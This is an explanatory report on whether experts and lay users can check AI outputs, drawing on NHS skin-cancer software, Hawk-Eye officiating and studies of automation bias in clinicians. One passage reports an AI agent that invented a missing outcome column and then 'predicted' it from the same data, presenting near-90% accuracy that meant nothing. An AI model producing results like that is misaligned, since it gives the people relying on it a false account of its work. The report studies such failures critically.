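# AI as decision support for experts and as decision-maker for lay users

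## What is the difference between supporting a decision and making one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce diagnoses, risk scores, forecasts, recommendations and rulings, and people act on them. In decision support, a person makes the decision, using the AI output as one input, and can decide against it. In a direct decision, the output determines the outcome, or its reader treats it as final, without separate human judgement. The same software, and even the same sentence on a screen, can be used in either way.

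Skin cancer referrals in England are an example of the difference. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), software from the company Skin Analytics, assesses moles and other skin lesions after a family doctor has referred the patient. Someone photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and the software returns a suspected diagnosis. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses treatments and devices for the National Health Service (NHS). NICE's *The technologies* says DERM can run as an automated tool or with a health professional reviewing its output, which is called a second read.

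Suppose DERM labels a mole benign, meaning it is probably harmless. A dermatologist acting as second reader also has the magnified image, and can call the patient in, compare the mole with the patient's others, and send it to a laboratory if doubt remains. In automated use, the NHS discharges the patient from the urgent cancer pathway and sends them the result. The patient has the letter, the mole and some memory of how long it has been there, and may well not pursue the matter further.

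The word "probably" also means less to the patient than it seems to. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those turn out to be skin cancer. A program that answered "harmless" every time would be right in about 94% of these urgent cases and would miss every cancer. A dermatologist who checked a hundred of its verdicts would find about six cancers it had called harmless, but a patient with one letter could not tell that program from a good one.

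### The role of the system and the reader of its output

Describing AI as "assisting" or "deciding" tends to conflate two questions. The first is what role the system has, which may be to inform, recommend, act unless someone vetoes it, or act alone. In *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, a study of AI tools in NHS consultations, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) tested arrangements across much of this range, from tools that bring up information to tools that deal with patients directly and leave a clinician to approve or veto the result later. Directiveness, or how strongly an output pushes its reader towards one action, usually increases as the system's role grows.

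The other question is who receives the output. An expert user is trained in the task and a lay user is not, so a doctor can be a lay user in another specialty. A decision subject is the person the decision is about, who may never have used the system and may learn only the result. A patient who photographs a mole and asks a chatbot about it is both a lay user and the subject, but if a family doctor sends the photograph to DERM, the patient is only the subject.

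The same software can make the decision for one patient and support a doctor's decision for another. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October 2026 that DERM had gone live across 18 NHS trusts, where it discharges patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist. But for patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest on a six-point scale, NICE recommends a dermatologist's review after DERM, as Skin Analytics' founder, Daly, noted in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*.

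| Role | Expert user | Lay user | Decision subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Software marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray for a radiologist | A smartwatch alerts its wearer to a possible irregular heartbeat | A doctor tells a patient the heart-attack risk that the QRISK calculator gave |
| Recommends | Watson for Oncology suggested cancer treatments to oncologists | Babylon's symptom checker advised people at home on whether to seek care | A New Jersey judge reads an algorithm-based recommendation on a defendant's release before trial |
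| Acts unless vetoed | The F-16's ground-collision system pulls the aircraft up unless the pilot overrides it | A wearable defibrillator shocks its wearer unless the wearer presses a button | Polish job centres' software sorted unemployed people into categories that a clerk could change |
| Acts alone | Airbus flight computers normally keep the aircraft within set limits whatever the pilot commands | An automated insulin pump adjusts its wearer's background dose | DERM discharges a patient without a dermatologist |

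Several of these systems are older automation rather than AI in today's sense, but the roles are the same. Each row in the table specifies what the machine may do, but not how much human judgement follows. For example, the smartwatch only provides information, but a wearer who treats the absence of an alert as proof of a healthy heart is still relying on the watch to make the decision.

### Levels of automation

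Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked the roles of machines on a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The scale became the standard reference. In its usual later wording, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, then always informs the human (7), informs the human on request (8), informs the human if it decides to (9) or ignores the human altogether (10).

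*Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that Sheridan and Verplank created their scale to counter the popular idea that systems were either automated or not, and never meant its levels as guidance for designers.

It also covered only choosing and carrying out an action, so it had no obvious place for software that marks a shadow on an X-ray without proposing an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, fixed this by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The X-ray software automates much of the analysis and none of the selection, while DERM in automated use extends automation to the last stage.

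Later researchers doubted how much the levels predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex systems, agreed with another critic that such models may not describe how operators behave, so their predictions may not match what is observed.

The more obvious gap in the mole example is that the levels describe how person and machine divide the work but assume the person is competent, which is reasonable for the operator of an underwater vehicle. A dermatologist and a patient who each receive one suggestion are both at level 4. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out newer terms that also leave out whether the human could recognise a wrong answer. A human is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing overall performance.

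### What a real check needs

To catch a wrong output, a reader needs four things.

The first is independent evidence, meaning information about the case that does not come from the AI and can show that the AI is wrong. For a mole, this might be the patient's history, a physical examination or a biopsy. A confidence score or an explanation from the same system is weaker evidence, because the same fault may produce both a wrong label and a reassuring explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists "information" among its conditions for oversight, but there the word refers to the system's confidence, drivers and limits. These are useful, but a user who has nothing else is still checking the system against itself.

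The reader also needs the skill to weigh that evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight matters most in rare events and in situations that demand deep familiarity, and that automation leaves people least prepared for these. A doctor who has approved correct "benign" labels for a year has had little practice at spotting the occasional melanoma that resembles an ordinary mole.

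The third condition is time, and the fourth is usable authority to decide against the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that people working under a throughput target should be able to override the system without harming their careers, which is a stricter test than whether they have a "reject" button.

The patient at home has plenty of time and the authority to decide whether to see a doctor. They may even have independent evidence that the photograph doesn't show, such as the mole having darkened last month. They mainly lack the skill to know whether that matters. A hurried clinician can have ample skill but only a minute per case.

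A label such as "advisory only" assigns the decision to a person without giving them independent evidence, the skill to judge it, enough time, or the freedom to disagree. A clinician might have to approve sixty advisory labels an hour from a list that omits the images. The tool is formally advisory, but the clinician has no independent evidence to apply any skill to, has one minute for each case, and falls behind by disagreeing. On a patient's phone, the label is accurate but uninformative, since an app can hardly do more than advise. Legal tests of human involvement are a separate matter, but a signature is little evidence that the result is accurate. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted item is correct.

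Calling an AI tool "decision support" affects who is blamed. Lawton and colleagues ran mock consultations in which actors played the patients and real clinicians had a simulated AI tool available. In some, the clinician decided whether to move a diabetes patient to insulin, and in others, whether to advise a caesarean section. Both the clinicians and the actors expected the clinician to be liable whatever happened. Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", because the clinician absorbs liability that arose partly from other people's earlier choices. The risk looks greatest when the system has already dealt with the patient and the clinician approves afterwards, perhaps without ever having seen the patient.

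### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance means following AI output that is wrong, as when a patient with an early melanoma reads "probably harmless" and cancels an appointment. Under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right, as when a dermatologist distrusts a correct "benign" label and removes a harmless mole, leaving a scar and using up a surgical slot. Both terms describe how a case turned out, so even a careful reader will sometimes over-rely or under-rely. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reader notices and does not act on. It does not measure under-reliance, so a doctor who rejected every label would have a perfect catch rate but get no benefit from the software.

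Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Researchers divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses what the system did not flag. The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty off Massachusetts in 1995 is an example of automation bias. The ship had lost its satellite positioning signal, and for more than 24 hours the crew followed an electronic chart whose position error kept growing. Lights on the shore, signals from other boats and the changed colour of the water over the shoals all contradicted the chart, but the crew did not act on them.

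That crew had independent evidence, professional training, a full day and complete authority over the ship. Those four conditions make a check possible, but people can still fail to make it. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affects both naive and expert users and that training alone does not prevent it. The size of the effect among experts has to be measured. Lay readers face an earlier problem because they lack the skill needed to make the check.

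### Goldman's novice problem

A person who cannot judge a claim may still be able to judge its source. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other. Much of what experts assert is what he calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether it is true. Often the novice cannot tell whether the evidence supports the conclusion either. Goldman listed five sources of evidence that a novice might use instead: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He was writing about human experts, but the list also applies well to someone using a chatbot alone.

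Such a user can use arguments as evidence, but only in a weak form. Goldman thought a novice could learn something from a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. A lone user sees no such debate, and if they ask the chatbot to argue the other side, the same system writes both sides. Goldman also warned that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because coached witnesses and skilled debaters give them too. The warning applies to chatbots, which are fluent whether they are right or wrong.

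Agreement takes more work to assess, and Goldman used probability theory to do it. Let H be the claim that the mole is harmless, X a first adviser who believes H, and Y a second who concurs. The strength of their joint support for H is a product of two ratios:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

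Y's agreement changes the odds only through the second ratio. If Y agrees with 90 in 100 of X's true verdicts and 30 in 100 of the false ones, Y's agreement triples the odds that the mole is harmless. If Y agrees with 90 in 100 of both, the ratio is 1 and the agreement doesn't change the odds. Goldman called this second kind of adviser a non-discriminating reflector, and his extreme case was a guru's blind follower. Two chatbots that learned from much the same text may come close to this, and so may a human reviewer. If X is an AI and Y is the doctor who signs off its labels, the doctor catches 70% of the AI's false verdicts in the first example and 10% in the second, so only the first doctor adds much to the AI's verdict.

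Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the principle behind this part of the paper, that opinions which are not independent add no weight. Coady argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. If Coady is right, a second chatbot's agreement could count for something even when the two systems have much in common, though the user would still have little idea how much weight to give it.

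A user has to look outside the conversation for third-party appraisals and evidence of interests. For example, NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* records that DERM carries a Class III CE mark, the European conformity mark for the highest-risk class of medical device. A general chatbot may have excellent examination scores, which are also an appraisal, but not of its answers about photographs of moles. On interests, Goldman cited a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A chatbot user can easily find out that a company wants their custom, but it is much harder to work out in which direction that biases an answer about a mole.

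Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. Claims that only experts can assess today can become checkable by anyone later. Few people can work out whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it does. Repairs and medical treatments can often be checked the same way, since patients can see whether they recover. "Probably harmless" is hard to check this way, because nothing happens if it is right and nothing may happen for months if it is wrong. With so few cancers among the referrals, even a bad system would build up a long run of apparent successes. One user's past conversations are also a very small sample, and perhaps about other subjects.

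A user working alone therefore starts with a weak version of the first source and has to look for the others. *Experts* found cause for "neither elation nor gloom". A later reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic. It accepts that novices cannot settle the issue themselves, doubts that judging the experts reliably leaves them better off, and proposes giving up the problem as Goldman posed it. For medical software, at least, institutions can gather a record that no patient could. NICE's *Recommendations* allow the NHS to use DERM for three years while it collects more evidence. NICE will then review the guidance.

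## What do cricket and tennis show about one system used in both ways?

Hawk-Eye is a camera system that estimates the path of a ball. Cricket and tennis both use it for close decisions, but cricket leaves the closest ones to the umpire, while tennis treats the system's answer as final. The technology is much the same in both sports, so most of the contrast comes from their rules. Television viewers, like the patient with a letter about a mole, receive a result that they can do little to check.

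### How Hawk-Eye estimates a ball's path

Paul Hawkins and David Sherry developed Hawk-Eye in 2000 at Roke Manor Research, a British engineering consultancy. According to CICES, a professional body for surveyors, it first appeared on television in May 2001, when Channel 4 used it in a cricket match between England and Pakistan.

Several cameras film the ball from different positions. The software finds the pixels that show the ball in each frame, then combines frames from two or more cameras to estimate the ball's position in three dimensions. Each estimate is slightly off, partly because a fast ball blurs, so the software looks for the path that best fits all the estimates and the physics of a ball in flight. The Conversation calls this a maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the path under which the observed positions would have been most probable. For a line call, the software calculates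 where that path meets the ground and compares the spot with a model of the court.

Collins and Evans, two social scientists at Cardiff University, gathered what was public about the system for *You cannot be serious!* (2008). Its cameras reportedly recorded 120 frames a second. At that rate, a ball moving at 80 miles an hour travels about 30 cm between frames, so the cameras will often miss the exact moment of the bounce. An early tennis version had particular trouble with half-volleys, which a player hits just after the ball bounces. The cameras often caught too little of the ball's upward path, so the software estimated it. Viewers see only a smooth animation of a ball landing, and Collins and Evans had met technically able science professors who did not realise it was a reconstruction.

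### Cricket's "umpire's call"

In cricket, a bowler tries to hit the wicket, a set of three upright stumps, and a batter defends it. If the batter's leg stops a ball that would have hit the wicket, the umpire can give the batter out "leg before wicket" (lbw), subject to some other conditions. Because the leg was in the way, nobody can see whether the ball would have hit. Hawk-Eye has to extend the ball's path beyond the last point the cameras recorded, which is harder than finding where a ball bounced. Hawkins put the error at no more than 5 mm in most cases, and no more than 20 mm even when the ball strikes the leg very soon after bouncing.

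A team can ask for a review of an lbw decision. If Hawk-Eye projects that the ball would have missed the stumps, the batter is not out. If at least half the ball would have hit them, the batter is out, provided the other conditions hold. If less than half would have hit, the umpire's original decision stands, a result known as "umpire's call". Two identical balls can therefore have opposite outcomes, which annoys many spectators, but everyone can see that the projection did not settle the matter.

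A cricket ball is about 72 mm across, so this zone is about 36 mm wide, much wider than the errors Hawkins gave. He said in Wisden that the system was far more accurate than the zone implied, and that a sport starting from scratch would probably not need the rule. The zone therefore not only covers measurement error but also preserves some of the umpire's authority and some of cricket's custom of giving the batter the benefit of the doubt. Collins and Evans reported a fear that taking every projection literally would produce so many lbw dismissals that matches would become much shorter and the sport would lose money.

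In 2008 cricket mostly used Hawk-Eye to inform television audiences, and for years commentators had described its projections as what would have happened. After cricket began using Hawk-Eye in its reviews, Collins and Evans came to regard cricket as the better model. In their 2012 paper, which Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* summarises, they argued that cricket uses Hawk-Eye well and tennis uses it badly. They later wrote a book with Christopher Higgins. Cardiff University's *Bad call* (2016) gives the book's objection to tennis, which is that overruling line judges with Hawk-Eye replaces one source of error with another and misleads spectators about it.

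### One millimetre in

In the fourth set of the 2007 Wimbledon men's final, officials called one of Rafael Nadal's shots out. He challenged the call, and Hawk-Eye showed the ball touching the line by 1 mm. The reversal gave Nadal a break point, which he won for a 3–0 lead. Roger Federer, his opponent, asked the umpire to turn the machine off.

Hawk-Eye's website gave the system's average error in tennis as 3.6 mm. If errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, that average corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.5 mm (3.6 × 1.25). Collins and Evans worked out that about one measurement in twenty would then be wrong by more than 9 mm.

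They did not calculate the chance that Nadal's shot was out. The following estimate does, on assumptions that are ours and not Hawk-Eye's: errors are normal, they lean neither way, and there is no other information about where the ball landed. The ball's true position then has a normal distribution centred 1 mm inside the edge of the line, and the chance that it was out is

P(out) = Φ(−1 ÷ 4.5) = Φ(−0.22) ≈ 0.41

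where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For a ball shown 10 mm in, the same formula gives Φ(−2.2), or about 1%. Tennis presented both as simply "in".

The assumptions could be wrong. Collins and Evans noted that very large errors might be physically impossible, and that the error for a fast shot is probably greatest along the direction of travel, which is the direction that matters at the baseline. But the conclusion does not depend much on the exact standard deviation. If it were half as large, the chance that the ball was out would still be about a third. Counting the officials' original "out" call as evidence would raise that chance.

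The International Tennis Federation (ITF), which tests line-calling systems, allowed for errors of this size. A system had to make the right call unless the ball landed within 5 mm of the line's outside edge. Within that band it could be wrong, as long as its measurement was no more than 10 mm from the true position. For example, it could measure a ball as 2 mm in when it had landed 4 mm out. The ITF told Collins and Evans that a full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 bounces, and never fewer than 80, of which around 10% landed within 5 mm of the edge. A system could therefore pass after being tested on about a dozen balls that close. Such balls are common in player challenges, making up roughly 13% of one set of 1,380 by Hawk-Eye's measurement.

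### What Collins and Evans wanted instead

Their proposal, the Automated Decision Principle, has three parts. Sports should use the technology to reduce random error, such as an umpire's lapse of attention. The technology should reproduce the systematic errors that human officials make, so that the professional game stays close to the one everyone else plays. Sports should also explain what they have done and attach a confidence level to each call.

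In cricket, this could mean testing lbw decisions against a slightly smaller virtual wicket. In tennis, the display could draw a circle of possible positions around the ball, and the point could be replayed if confidence in the call was below, say, 99%. Under the second part of the principle, the machine would have called Nadal's shot out even if it really was 1 mm in, because a human official would have seen it as out.

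Collins and Evans also noticed that broadcasts of the 2008 Australian Open did not show the ordinary television replay when Hawk-Eye had made the decision, so viewers had no independent evidence to check Hawk-Eye's animation against. Hawkins told Wisden that tennis graphics are occasionally adjusted to make a tight decision easier to understand, but these adjustments also make a doubtful call look clearer than it was.

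Officials could have evidence that the rules did not let them use. In Dubai in March 2007, Mikhail Youzhny won a challenge against Nadal although the ball's mark on the court appeared to be outside the line. By Nadal's account, the chair umpire agreed that the ball was out. Youzhny thought so too. The mark was evidence independent of Hawk-Eye, and the umpire had the training and time to read it, but he had to accept Hawk-Eye's result.

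### The case for the tennis approach

Hawk-Eye defended its call in the 2007 final by explaining that a fast ball flattens and skids when it lands. The ball can therefore touch the line for an instant and leave the ground well beyond it, so that it looks out to the naked eye and on a television replay. *This is Hampshire* reported this defence, along with the All England Club's statement that the system had passed an "exhaustive" series of tests before the tournament. In its own analysis, Hawk-Eye conceded that it could not prove the ball was 1 mm in, only that this was likely.

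The skid is a good reason to distrust the eye on such shots, but it does not reduce the machine's random error, and a system could meet the ITF's tolerances while getting a ball like this wrong. The skid is also a weak reason to withhold the replay, because even a replay that misleads by a few millimetres would expose a gross failure.

A second reply was that viewers did not need protecting. *Technology Aids in Referee Decision Making* (2013) argued that the sporting public understands uncertainty well, that human line calls never came with a margin of error either, and that anyone who warns of harm should provide evidence. The request for evidence is fair, since Collins and Evans had not tested what viewers believed. (Researchers have since tested displays of uncertainty on users of AI.) But the argument relies on a comparison with weather forecasts, and people who read a forecast find out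 whether it rained, while a tennis viewer who sees only the animation never finds out where the ball landed.

The strongest argument for tennis's approach may be that a sport can define the machine's call as correct. Collins and Evans discussed this using cricket's bails, the two small sticks that rest on top of the stumps. A ball that brushes the stumps without dislodging a bail does not break the wicket, and nobody calls the bails inaccurate. If players accepted Hawk-Eye in the same way, a call decided by 1 mm would be bad luck rather than a possible error. According to Daily Maverick (2013), tennis had already reached this point because everyone accepted its instant answers, while cricket's reviews seemed to cause "more contention than calm". Federer and Nadal, however, evidently did not accept Hawk-Eye's calls in this way in 2007.

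A fair comparison also has to include the officials whom Hawk-Eye corrected. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' calls in men's professional matches with Hawk-Eye's record of where each ball landed. Before players could challenge calls, officials were wrong on about 14% of balls within 100 mm of the line and about a third of those within 20 mm. Under the assumptions used for Nadal's shot, and with balls spread evenly across the strip, Hawk-Eye would be wrong on about 9% of balls within 20 mm. The study treated Hawk-Eye's readings as the truth, so the officials' error rates include some of Hawk-Eye's errors, but these cannot explain most of the gap.

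### How officials changed under review

Almog and colleagues were mainly interested in what officials did once they knew a machine might overrule them. Their data covered 109 matches without challenges and 589 with them, from the years around the system's introduction in 2006. The officials made their calls without seeing Hawk-Eye's assessment, which could be used only if a player challenged the call.

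With review in place, officials called more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. The likely reason is that a wrong "out" call causes the official more trouble when it is overturned. Overturning a wrong "in" call usually settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too.

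There was no sign that having review to correct their mistakes made officials careless. Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, accuracy was about the same or slightly better. The exception was serves within 20 mm, where the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only events observed both with and without review, the shift towards "in" was similar but statistically uncertain.

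Challenges also corrected only about a third of the wrong "in" calls and a fifth of the wrong "out" calls within 100 mm of the line. Even so, the corrections and the officials' own changes together reduced errors from about 14 to 9 in every 100 calls this close to the line.

### Electronic officiating in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Wimbledon removed its line judges and used Hawk-Eye to make the calls, rather than only to review calls that players challenged. The system used more than 450 cameras on 18 courts, according to RNZ (2025).

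On 6 July, someone accidentally switched off the line-calling system for part of Centre Court during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. KSL's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* (2025) reports that the system was off for three points. On the third, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when a shot by Kartal clearly landed beyond the baseline, and the system made no call. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, could have ruled on the shot himself but had the point replayed, and Kartal went on to win the game. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her afterwards that he had thought the ball was out.

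This was close to an error of omission. A system that calls only "out" is silent both when a ball is in and when it is not working. Two other officials should have told Helwerth about the fault but did not. Under the old arrangement, a line judge would have made the call, and Hawk-Eye's absence would have mattered only if a player challenged it. The club responded by changing the system so that operators could no longer switch off the tracking manually. Its chief executive, Sally Bolton, blamed human error and objected to the press calling the system AI.

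That fix dealt with one cause, and RNZ reported another error within days. Arriyadiyah's *عطل تقني يوقف تصفيات ويمبلدون* (2026) reported that a line-calling fault stopped play on every court in Wimbledon's qualifying competition in June 2026, the second disruption that week. Later that summer, the US Open began to signal faults and "out" calls with red lights on the net posts of two courts, as Dickson described in *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls* (2026). The lights make a call easier to notice but don't show how far out the ball was.

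Major League Baseball, by contrast, kept its human umpires in 2026. They still judge whether each pitch passed through the strike zone, the area over home plate that a batter has to defend, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call. A tracking system then gives the final answer, which nobody in the game has a way to check. Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) counted 10,557 challenges in the first season, of which 5,686 succeeded. Catchers, who crouch directly behind the plate, won 59% of theirs, against 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers. All of them are experts, so training alone does not explain the differences, but the catchers' view of the pitch may. The figures cover only challenged calls, so they do not show how many wrong calls players let pass.

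### Where sport stops being a guide

If tennis rules that a ball is in whenever Hawk-Eye shows it in, the call is correct by definition. The NHS can decide that a "benign" label from DERM, the skin cancer software, is enough to discharge a patient, but that decision doesn't make the label correct, and a melanoma labelled benign will keep growing.

For the same reason, the part of the Automated Decision Principle that calls for reproducing systematic human error does not apply in medicine. Reproducing such errors protects a game's traditions, but in a clinic it would mean building software to miss the cancers that doctors already miss.

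Errors in sport also tend to do about equal harm in either direction, since a wrong call gives one player a point that belonged to the other, whereas a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Almog and colleagues calculated from their tennis data that if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times the harm of a mistaken "out" call, a forecast that ignored the officials' change of behaviour would overstate the benefit of Hawk-Eye. A hospital that introduces a machine check could likewise overstate its benefit if it counts total errors without looking at which kind its doctors have started to make.

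Umpire's call looks like the most useful part of the sporting model for medicine, because it leaves doubtful cases to a person. But in cricket the umpire's decision only has to be final, and the review gives the umpire no new evidence. A dermatologist needs to be right about a doubtful mole, and can get more evidence by removing it and sending it to a laboratory.

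## Do experts catch the machine's mistakes?

A dermatologist who doubts the software's "benign" label can examine the mole again or remove it. Rules that require a professional to review the software's advice assume that professionals will usually doubt it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they followed it. Many did, including some with long experience. In other experiments, doctors ignored good advice, which can also harm patients and is harder to notice.

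### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and brain scans

In the best-known experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

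*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by readers' experience. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Very experienced readers did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

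The radiologists saw a suggestion in both conditions, so the gap combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with the help given by right ones. The error rate of 12 in 40 was also part of the experiment's design, not an estimate for any real product. A radiologist might learn to distrust a tool that failed so often, or might find rarer errors even harder to spot.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, which is a bulge in the wall of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced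 readers.

Thirty readings per group is weak evidence that senior readers are not misled by the machine's mistakes, especially given the mammography results. The form of the advice may partly explain the difference. A mark on a scan shows the reader exactly where to look, and someone who has seen many harmless variations can recognise another. A BI-RADS category rates the whole image, so a reader who disagrees has to work out what in the image might have led to it.

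### Faulty advice from language models

Doctors now also consult chatbots built on large language models, which answer in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

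Physicians given the unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Only three of the six recommendations in the faulty set contained errors, so the loss on those cases must have been larger than the average, at about 28 points if the errors had no effect on the other three. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

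The trial compared faulty AI help with good AI help, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the damage from faulty help, though the training clearly did not prevent it.

Errors that researchers plant may be easier or harder to catch than a model's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's own errors. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries each received 16 multiple-choice questions, which they first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After judging whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. The share of correct answers rose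 from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published counts make it possible to work out what happened in each kind of case:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

In the second row, physicians who had started with the right answer dropped it in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. They dropped it in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they didn't.

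Relying on the citations was sensible, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a source seemed to support its answer and on 66% of the others. Relying on them failed when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The physicians' opinions may also have shaped the ratings, rather than the reverse, since someone already persuaded by an answer is likely to read its sources generously.

### Specialists and doctors outside their field

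Emergency doctors often look at chest X-rays, but radiologists have much more training in reading them. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice, and each doctor received wrong advice on two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

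Each doctor received wrong advice in two cases. Among the doctors in internal and emergency medicine, 42% misdiagnosed both cases and 17% got both right. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both and 28% got both right. Specialist training clearly helped, but the radiologists also differed a great deal among themselves, with about 38 getting both cases wrong and about 39 getting both right. Some of that difference will have been luck, since each had only two such cases.

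Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy or to that of the other doctors. A hospital therefore can't assume that a radiologist who expresses doubts about AI will be good at catching its mistakes.

The same group later gave 222 physicians only correct advice, sometimes with a mark on the X-ray showing where the problem was (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). The marks improved the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7%, to the radiologists' level. The radiologists gained less from the marks, and their gain could have been chance. Doctors working outside their specialty thus seem to benefit more when the AI is right, but they are also more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Both effects apply if a hospital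 gives such a tool to emergency doctors at night, when no radiologist is available.

Other professions show a similar pattern. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists use the same AI agent on a data-science hiring exercise. They had to predict which employees would leave a company, using data that did not record who had left. By default, the agent made up the missing record from some of the columns, then "predicted" it from the same columns, so its accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless. Eleven of the 20 submissions contained an error of this kind.

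Participants with more data-science expertise broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions more often. They also finished less of the work in the 30 minutes allowed, so a manager who judged the submissions only by completeness might have preferred the novices'. Twenty participants are too few to measure the size of either effect.

### When experts reject good advice

Under-reliance is hard to detect because a doctor who ignores a correct suggestion looks much like one who never received it. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer failed to adopt CORA's correct one in 61 of 171 cases. They abandoned their own correct answers at about the same rate, but under-reliance accounted for more than three times as many missed correct answers because the physicians were wrong much more often than CORA was.

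*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a widely noticed trial, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half of them had access to a language model. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily have been chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, yet having access to it barely improved physicians' scores.

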